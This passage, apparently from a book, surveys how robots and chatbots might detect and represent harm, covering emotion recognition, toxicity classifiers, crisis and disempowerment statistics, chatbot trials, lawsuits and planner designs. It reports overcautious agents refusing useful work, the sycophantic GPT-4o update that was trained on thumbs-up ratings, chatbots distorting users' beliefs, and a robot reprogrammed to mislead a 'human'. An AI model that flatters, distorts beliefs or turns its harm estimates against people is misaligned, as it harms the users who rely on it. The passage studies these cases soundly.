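A strong reaction isn't good evidence of harm either. One film in the neckband study showed a robot falling over while playing football, which is surprising and possibly funny but hurts nobody. The contests' labels record whether an action failed or whether somebody expected it to, not whether anyone was hurt. Harm can also occur when everything goes to plan, as when a surgeon's correct incision makes a student wince. A robot could sensibly treat a startled bystander as a reason to stop and look around, then use other evidence to find out what happened.

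### Can a face reveal an emotion?

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) raise a more general objection in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, challenging the common assumption that we can readily infer people's emotions from their facial movements. According to the Association for Psychological Science, which published the paper, they reviewed more than 1,000 findings and concluded that typical studies miss how much expressions vary in real life.

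A machine can infer fear from a face only if frightened people usually make a certain expression and other people rarely do. But people can be afraid with a blank face, and they may widen their eyes because a friend has walked in. A later study that Barrett worked on looked at photographs of actors portraying emotions. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that the actors used varied expressions for the same emotion, and that similar expressions didn't reliably go with one emotion.

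Other psychologists think Barrett underrates the evidence. Keltner, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a reply to an earlier newspaper article of hers, defending research that finds people interpret certain expressions similarly across cultures. In 2021, he and colleagues published an analysis of 6 million online videos from 144 countries. Using a neural network, they found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world.

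That is good evidence of a pattern across millions of people, but nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, because an expression can be more common in frightening situations everywhere and still be a poor guide to whether a particular person is afraid. A robot has to judge the particular person, so Barrett's objection matters more here. It applies less strongly to pain, because grimaces are often automatic, but detectors that are wrong about a quarter of the time suggest that the link between pain and facial expression is unreliable too.

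### Distress and lasting harm

Even a correct reading of fear would show only that a person is distressed. Psychological harm has to last, so it takes time to identify. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, doctors can diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only if the symptoms have lasted more than a month and cause significant distress or impair the person's life.

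The bus driver in Tallinn was too upset to finish his shift. If he slept badly for a week and then recovered, he suffered distress, but if he still had nightmares two months later and couldn't bring himself to drive past the junction, he might have PTSD. In either case, a camera in his cab would have recorded the same face on the evening of the accident. A calm face would not have ruled out PTSD either, since some people don't develop the full disorder until at least six months after the event.

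A robot that lived with him could collect better evidence. It might notice that he was sleeping less or had stopped going out. But one of the main symptoms is unwanted memories of the event, which he would have to tell somebody about, and a doctor would still have to connect them to the accident. (What people type or say to a conversational program is a further source of evidence, with difficulties of its own.)

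### Fear of moving robots

Robots can cause distress without touching anyone. In 2007, the roboticists Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft published an experiment in which 36 people sat near a robot arm as it moved. The researchers recorded heart rate, skin conductance and the activity of the muscle that draws the brows together, and asked the volunteers how anxious, calm and surprised they felt. Fast movements made people more anxious. At high speed, a path planner designed to reduce danger to a person nearby caused less anxiety and surprise than a conventional one.

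The body signals were more useful for estimating how aroused people were than whether the feeling was pleasant. A robot using them could slow down whenever someone's arousal rose, even if it couldn't distinguish fear from excitement. The experiment measured reactions over minutes, so it can't show whether working beside such a robot for years would damage anyone's health.

### What the rules count as harm

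Standards for robot designers cover mild distress, even when no one is physically hurt. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, defines "ethical harm" as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and its examples include stress, embarrassment and anxiety. ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, treats mental stress as a hazard that manufacturers should reduce.

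Compensation law sets a higher standard. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises a new EU directive that lets people claim for death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A brief fright would not normally qualify. PTSD could, but only if the claimant also proved that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A reading from the robot's camera might support a claim by showing that the person was terrified at the time, but it could not replace the medical finding.

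The difference makes sense because designers can reduce fear cheaply before a robot goes on sale, while a court needs a reason to make somebody pay. But it means a robot could correctly report "no compensable harm" after an encounter that its designers should have prevented.

The EU's AI Act also limits where machines may detect distress. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these exceptions are narrow and do not allow employers to monitor stress levels in general. The Act's preamble states that pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so a system that detected only pain would fall outside the ban.

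The Act treats pain and fear differently, but they can produce similar signals that sensors can't reliably tell apart. A care home could use a camera to monitor a resident's face for pain, since the resident isn't at work and pain isn't an emotion under the Act. If the same camera inferred from a carer's face that she was afraid of the lifting robot, the home would need to show that it was doing so for her safety.

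## Measuring harm done by speech

If the carer told a chatbot that the lifting robot frightened her, the chatbot would have her own account of the fear, which the camera lacked. Conversational programs regularly receive accounts like this, and their makers can search the text for signs of distress. The programs' replies can also do harm. A transcript records those replies exactly, but it is much weaker evidence of how they affected the reader.

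Knowing that a message is of a harmful kind is not enough to tell whether it harmed the person who received it. Suppose a man politely asks a colleague when she and her husband are going to have children. Most people wouldn't mind the question, but she had a miscarriage the week before, and it upsets her for days. Another colleague tells her friend that he is a useless idiot, but they are both laughing about the football match they lost 4–0 that morning. A program that scored the two remarks for offensiveness would probably flag only the insult.

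A longer recording would help with the friends, because it would include the laughter, but not with the colleague, who smiled when she answered and has told nobody at work about the miscarriage.

### What people do in speaking

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things a speaker can do with one sentence. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant, "You have to be out by Friday." Uttering words with that meaning is the locutionary act. He also gives her notice in saying this, which is the illocutionary act. If she panics as a result, causing that panic is the perlocutionary act.

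An observer who knew the tenancy rules and knew that the speaker was the landlord could establish that he had given notice without looking at the tenant. The observer would have to look at her to find out whether she panicked, since she might have wanted to leave anyway and be pleased.

Rae Langton argued in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) that some speech is itself a harmful act, apart from any effect it later has on somebody. Her clearest example is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who, in enacting a law, says that black people may not vote. Because he speaks with the legislature's authority, he takes away the right by saying this, even from people who never hear the speech.

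Langton's more disputed claim is that pornography subordinates women in a similar way, by ranking them as inferior and legitimating discrimination against them. The legal philosopher Leslie Green objected that pornographers have nothing comparable to the power the legislator gets from his office, since the state, churches and families all compete with them for influence and mostly disapprove of them.

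In *Just Words* (2019), Mary Kate McGowan argues that ordinary remarks change what is acceptable in a group, even when the speaker has no formal authority and often without anyone intending it. If someone mocks a new colleague's accent and the others laugh, mocking him may become normal. For McGowan, speech constitutes harm when it enacts a norm and people's compliance with that norm causes the harm. She largely accepts the objection that this is only a special way of causing harm, but thinks how the harm comes about matters, because someone who sets a rule is more closely involved in what follows than someone whose words just trigger it.

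If speech only causes harm, a machine would need evidence of what happens to people afterwards. If some speech itself constitutes harm, the machine would also need to know the speaker's standing and the group's rules, which might be available at the moment of speaking but are rarely written in the message.

### Training a program to label messages

Software that screens online comments classifies each message but doesn't measure its effect on the reader. Engineers collect comments, pay several people to judge each one, and train a program to predict those judgements. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes the widely used tool Perspective, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

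Suppose ten people read a comment and six call it toxic, so that the share is $y=0.6$. If the program gives the comment a score of $p$, a common training method adjusts the program to reduce the quantity

$$L=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=y$. A score of 0.6 therefore predicts that about six readers in ten would call the comment toxic. It doesn't mean that the comment is 60% as bad as the worst one, or that it has a 60% chance of hurting the person it was aimed at. That person's reaction appears nowhere in the calculation.

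Many collections of labelled comments keep only the majority's verdict, so a six-to-four vote is recorded simply as "toxic". This makes classifiers look better than they are. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues compared a toxicity classifier with individual readers' judgements, after allowing for readers who contradict themselves. The usual measure of such classifiers, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Guessing would give 0.5. Much of the remaining error is unavoidable for a program that gives everyone the same answer, because readers disagree with one another.

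The results also depend on who labels the training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on popular collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as other tweets. The bias came partly from the labels. When the researchers told labelers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were less likely to call it offensive. Outsiders had mistaken words that are friendly among the people who use them for insults, and the classifiers learned from those labels.

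Those programs scored short texts in isolation, so their results are a poor guide to current systems. Companies now often give a large language model written definitions and have it judge a whole conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 this way to look for conversations in which an AI assistant might distort someone's beliefs or decisions. The model rated each conversation on four levels, from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because a program that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

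To save computation, a smaller model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. It kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe sign, and the rest never reached the better model. The human ratings are also judgements about a text, so even perfect agreement with them would not show what happened to the user.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

Companies that run chatbots can apply such classifiers to real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT, published in October of that year:

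| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. In the first row, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15% would be around 1.2 million people.

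OpenAI warns that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms, but it gives no rate for false alarms or missed cases. False alarms could be a large part of the total, as they are for any detector of something rare. If the system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, those mistakes would equal two-thirds of the figure for suicidal planning. It might flag a novelist or a worried nurse, for example. Missed cases lower the estimate, since people planning suicide don't always mention it to a chatbot.

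Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's replies to people in serious difficulty. They judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o. The experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which should be easier to judge than what the reply did to somebody.

In automated tests on suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The bigger limitation is that compliance rates do not measure a reply's effect on the reader, who can be in despair after a reply that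 follows every guideline or call a friend after a clumsy one.

### Beliefs and decisions in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment, which is less obvious than a crisis. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This resembles the harm Nagel saw in the betrayed man, since a disempowered person can feel perfectly well.

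The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Software rated the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones, so that the researchers did not have to read private messages. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. This category is broader than any of OpenAI's, and the figure is a share of conversations instead of users, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly.

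The rates depend heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Some transcripts also showed signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.018% of conversations, people appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret because they still held those beliefs. Regret can therefore help detect bad decisions, but it is a poor sign of false beliefs because the more fully people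 accept a belief, the less likely they are to complain.

Sharma and colleagues also found users who called the chatbot "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. Although a chatbot has no official authority, these users give it something like the authority that Langton's argument requires. When it tells one of them that a friend is toxic, the remark may work more like a ruling than an opinion.

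In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain. New models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in chatbots, or different people may have started rating conversations.

### When approval points the wrong way

Users' ratings may not show that a conversation has gone badly. Chatbots usually offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use the results in training. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was lower than average only when users seemed to regret their actions or judgments.

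OpenAI had already seen problems when such ratings influenced training. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, as the robot Herbie does in "Liar!". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

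Developers train such models partly by rewarding some responses more than others. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in a trial release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release, and the company began to withdraw the update on Monday.

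The expert testers had the better evidence, even though they couldn't put a number on it. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal. That should help when people regret a conversation a week later, but it won't help when they are still satisfied because they still believe something false.

Users may choose flattery even when they can easily compare it with alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best,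 but they were no more likely than other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

Approval still has some value, since someone who presses thumbs-up after a comforting reply may really have needed comfort. But the button measures how the conversation felt at the time, so a harm detector trained on it would tend to miss harms that feel good.

### Trials of chatbot use

Records of real conversations can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. To estimate that, researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of conversation and later ask them how they are doing.

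*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

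The differences between the assigned groups were very small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, with a regression coefficient of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot (0.06 lower on a scale from 1 to 5). Across the whole trial, loneliness and socialising both fell a little, but because every participant used a chatbot, the holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

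People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. This does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose marriage broke up in the second week would probably become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. A second paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports in its full title that such support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

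*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could easily miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects in this field are smaller than that.

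Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships. But the scale measured only the size of the impact, not its direction, so a person who thought the chatbot had improved a friendship counted the same as one who thought it had damaged a friendship.

In a much larger British trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. Each of 2,028 adults talked with one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

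People who used the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They also found the chatbot 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval ±0.05 standard deviations), so the warmer versions could not have done much good or harm on average over that month.

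The averages hide differences between people. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is statistical, not a diagnosis, and the study didn't follow these people to find out whether their lives got worse.

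Whether emotional conversation appeared harmful in the trial also depended on the comparison group. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics for a month, by 0.06 standard deviations, but about the same as people who had only one conversation. The second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study.

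To isolate the effects of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. In their longest study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these over three weeks or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the researchers had planned in advance to treat the satisfaction measure as exploratory. They had also picked topics where agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

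We can infer very little about any one person from a difference of that size. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who used the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could still add up across hundreds of millions of users, which is reasonable if the effects last longer than the study did.

Some trials of chatbots designed to help people have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over a university semester among students with and without a wellbeing app, but it fell faster among those with the app. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting reduction in distress after a single session, compared with people who only filled in questionnaires. The benefit depends on what the chatbot is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment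 and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen person. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

Trials of this size are also unlikely to detect rare, severe harm. If daily use of a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case. At that rate, a service with 800 million users would have 80,000 cases. Researchers also monitor participants for their safety, which makes a crisis less likely in a trial than in ordinary use.

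### Suicide cases in court

Families who blame a chatbot for a suicide have to prove in court that it caused that particular person's death, which an average result from an experiment cannot show. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions, such as when a hospital had a duty to protect a suicidal patient.

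In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died in February 2024 sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

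The causal question then becomes whether the boy would have lived if the company had designed the app differently, for example with stronger protections for children. The family need not identify a particular sentence that killed him. But the judge had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true when she ruled on the motion, so she did not decide whether the app caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

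In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, both sides rely on the same conversations between a 16-year-old and ChatGPT. His parents, who brought the suit, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the program directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

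Under California law, a defendant's conduct has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. This suits cases with several causes better than a strict but-for test, though jurors must decide how much is substantial. They can read in the transcripts what the program wrote and how the boy answered, but not what he would have done if he had never used it.

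### After the conversation ends

A chatbot has no record of what happens after a user leaves the conversation. If someone describes a crisis and never comes back, they may have recovered, found a therapist, switched to another chatbot or died, and the record would be the same in every case. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice and regrets it also has little reason to return and say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their rates of actual disempowerment as a probable lower limit.

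The study examined each conversation separately to protect privacy. Linking a user's conversations over months would reveal more, such as whether someone who believed in March that they were being followed had lost their job by June. But it would also require the company to keep long-term records on its most vulnerable users, and some of them would then say less.

The alternative is to ask people later, but many do not answer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. In the study, sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the 743 people who did not reply, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they didn't. They may have been too unwell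 to fill in a survey, for example, or too busy with new friends.

A survey of users would still leave out the people they talk about. In the Claude conversations with the potential to distort reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude told some users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic", and some of these users appear to have ended relationships because of it. Their partners may have been harmed by conversations they never saw, and unless they contact the company themselves, its only information about them will be the users' descriptions.

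## Robots and models built to represent harm

Harm affects what a machine does only if something inside the machine represents it. A chatbot's logs might hold thousands of complaints about users' partners without the program acting differently because one of those partners was hurt. Designers have tried representing harm with logical conditions, scores, simulated accidents and running totals, and have recently asked models trained on text and images to judge what is dangerous.

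Few attempts to build ethical principles into software have started from the idea of harm. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews this research. Its tables list 22 works under utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, and only two under "Do No Harm".

### Conditions a planner must not disturb

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They also imagine a program that frees disk space, as ordered, by deleting files that have no backup.

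Their remedy changes the planner, the part of an agent that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A person gives the planner conditions to protect, each written as a logical sentence and marked "dont-disturb". A plan respects the condition $C$ if

$$W_0\models C\theta\;\Rightarrow\;W_j\models C\theta\quad\text{for every step } j$$

Here $W_0$ describes the world when the agent receives its order, $W_j$ describes it after action $j$, and $\theta$ picks out a particular file or person. In words, whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after every action.

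For the disk-cleaning program, the condition might be that every file either exists or has a copy on tape. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each condition. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible repairs:

| Repair | When the planner can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true at the start | the file had already gone |
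| Confront | the effect happens only in some circumstances, which the planner can prevent | a tool deletes old files only when the disk is full, so the planner frees some space first |
| Evade | the condition can be met in another way | the planner copies the file to tape before deleting it |
| Refuse | always | the planner drops the action and looks for another |

The check is quick. An agent that scored outcomes instead might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one.

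A weaker condition, "restore", applies only when the agent has finished. It makes the agent tidy up after itself, for instance by recompressing any files it had to expand. A user's orders override "restore" conditions but not "dont-disturb" ones, so the agent may leave a file expanded if the task requires it, but may not destroy the only copy of a file.

Weld and Etzioni's planner represents harm only as violations of conditions that somebody has written. These conditions resemble the temporal account of harm because they compare each later state with the state at the start. They share that account's weaknesses, and they also give no protection when they are already violated at the start. Suppose the Cruise taxi had planned its pull-over under the condition that every pedestrian must stay unhurt. The woman underneath was already hurt when the planning began, so dragging her would not have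 violated the condition.

The planner also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni say the first two are the most important to weaken. The taxi's software had no record of a person under the car, and a planner cannot protect someone missing from its description of the world.

They also doubted that an agent should stop people from harming themselves. Such an agent might reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent, as the robots at Asimov's space station did when they kept dragging technicians out of weak radiation. They suspected users would find it extremely annoying.

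Scheutz (2016), in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, describes a robot that is permitted to disobey any instruction that could cause harm. It might refuse to walk forward with a knife while a chef stands in front of it. But almost any instruction could cause harm. A ball thrown out of a window may land on the grass or make a driver swerve, and a child who wants the ball outside may trick the robot by pretending to play catch and then ducking so that the ball goes out the window. The robot can apply the rule only after working out what could happen, and Scheutz says his programs are still a long way from handling such examples.

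### Duties with degrees

The conditions in Weld and Etzioni's planner are either met or broken. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson used degrees instead. In their work on medical decisions, each possible action gets a whole number from −2 to 2 for how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties: to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy.

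Their program learned to weigh these numbers from cases that ethicists had settled. It arrived at the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or give up a great deal of benefit. A later version reminded patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered the greatest harm that missing a dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. If the patient kept refusing, the program eventually notified the doctor.

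Suppose the greatest harm is 2 and takes four hours to develop. If the harm rises evenly, the program's figure will reach 1 after two hours. This is a reasonable estimate of expected harm, but the program doesn't detect actual harm. It calculates the figure from the time elapsed and a doctor's estimate, so the result would be the same if the patient had already collapsed or had taken the tablet from another packet.

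Hutler and colleagues generally support teaching machines from examples like this, but worry that a robot could learn the wrong lesson from dilemmas written for human adults. For example, a robot may be wrong to question whether a patient's choice is autonomous even when a nurse would be right to do so.

### Simulating a fall into a hole

An agent that predicts the results of its actions needs fewer numbers from a doctor, but a person still has to specify which results are bad. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", which simulates each action the robot could take next and predicts where the robot and anyone nearby will end up. The program then scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

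In their illustration, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground:

| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the human falls in |

If every action left the human equally safe, the robot would choose whatever was safe for itself. Here the actions differ, so it picks the one least dangerous for the human, which is to bump into her. Winfield and colleagues point out that this resembles Asimov's First Law, including the clause about inaction. The score of 4 lets the robot represent a small harm as acceptable when it prevents a large one, which Weld and Etzioni's planner could not do with a "dont-disturb" condition.

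In the experiment, another small robot played the human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software, and the "human" could not sense it. Overhead cameras tracked the robots' positions. A laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real speed and repeated the process every half-second, which allowed 300 seconds of simulated time per cycle. Simulating each action used 10 of those seconds, so the robot could compare about 30 actions before it had to choose again.

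With one "human" at risk, the robot succeeded in every run. It left its route and drove into the path of the "human", another robot, whose obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. The first robot then went back to its route.

The researchers then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole. They deliberately wrote no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should decide that. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

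The robot usually had enough time to save one of the two endangered robots. Winfield explains in a blog post about the experiment, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), that the robot sometimes "dithers". It would start towards one of them, and half a second later the new simulation would favour the other. The controller kept no record of its earlier choice, so nothing made it finish a rescue it had begun. The robot did as well as it did because small accidents of timing sometimes put one robot in danger slightly before the other.

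A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had anticipated the problem in *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots faced with two equal harms choose at random and then stick to the choice. That rule would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures without a better measure of harm, because the problem was how the robot acted on its estimates of danger, which were good enough.

The trials did not test whether the robot could perceive harm, because it received the positions of the hole and of everyone in the arena from an external source. Its model of the arena was also fixed, so it could not have responded to a new hole. In the trials, "harm" meant a position inside a square and "human" meant another robot. Such labels can make a simple signal look like moral perception. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot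 obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it was only avoiding sources of heat.

Winfield's claims are more modest. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes the view that such a robot can consider consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration, but can't choose the right action overall.

### Turning the score around

A machine that can predict harm can also use the prediction to cause it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two humanoid robots play a guessing game. One played a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played an assistant that had the answer. Once a second, the assistant worked out which button the "human" was approaching and simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing to either button. In the simulations, the "human" always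 went where the assistant pointed.

For each predicted outcome, the assistant calculated a desirability $q$ from the final distance $d$, in metres, between the "human" and the wrong button:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

A "human" standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores more than 0.99. The assistant therefore waved its arms and pointed to the correct button if the "human" started towards the wrong one, and did nothing if the "human" was already going the right way.

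The researchers then changed one line of code. When the assistant calculated $q$ from its own distance instead of the "human's", it went to the correct button itself and ignored the other player. When they put a minus sign in front of the "human's" score, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was about to win.

All three versions made the same predictions and measured harm in the same way, and differed only in how they used that information. The experiment is a reason not to take an accurate representation of harm as evidence of good intentions. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent this kind of misuse and that laws will have to.

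### A variable called guilt

When Winfield's robot failed to save anyone, it turned around and drove on to its goal, and the failure had no effect on its later choices. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam proposed a way for a robot's failures to affect what it does next. Their "ethical adaptor", published in 2009, is software for a military robot. Before the robot fires, the software estimates the damage to civilians and buildings. Afterwards it compares the estimate with an assessment of the damage done. If the damage was worse than expected, the software raises a number called "guilt".

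As the number passes a series of thresholds, the software disables more of the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Above the highest threshold, the robot may not use lethal force at all. The number does not fall during the mission. A bad outcome therefore restricts what the robot can do next, as the designers wanted, whether or not the number has anything to do with feeling guilty.

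The comparison measures prediction error more than harm. A robot that expected to injure ten civilians and injured ten would have no reason to raise its guilt, while one that expected to injure none and injured one would. This makes some sense as a test of whether the robot's predictions can be trusted, but it would be a poor measure of the suffering the robot had caused. The design therefore depends on other rules to forbid attacks expected to hurt too many people.

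The mechanism also needs a report of the observed damage. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe Arkin's work as based on simulation, and a simulation can give the software the true number of casualties. After a real attack, the robot might have only aerial images, which could show a collapsed wall but not the people beneath it. The guilt level would then stay low even after the worst mistakes.

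People may not supply the right figure quickly either. Twenty minutes after the taxi dragged the woman in San Francisco, Cruise had classed the crash as a minor collision. A guilt variable based on that report would hardly have changed, and the fleet would have kept driving under the same rules.

### Penalties for side effects

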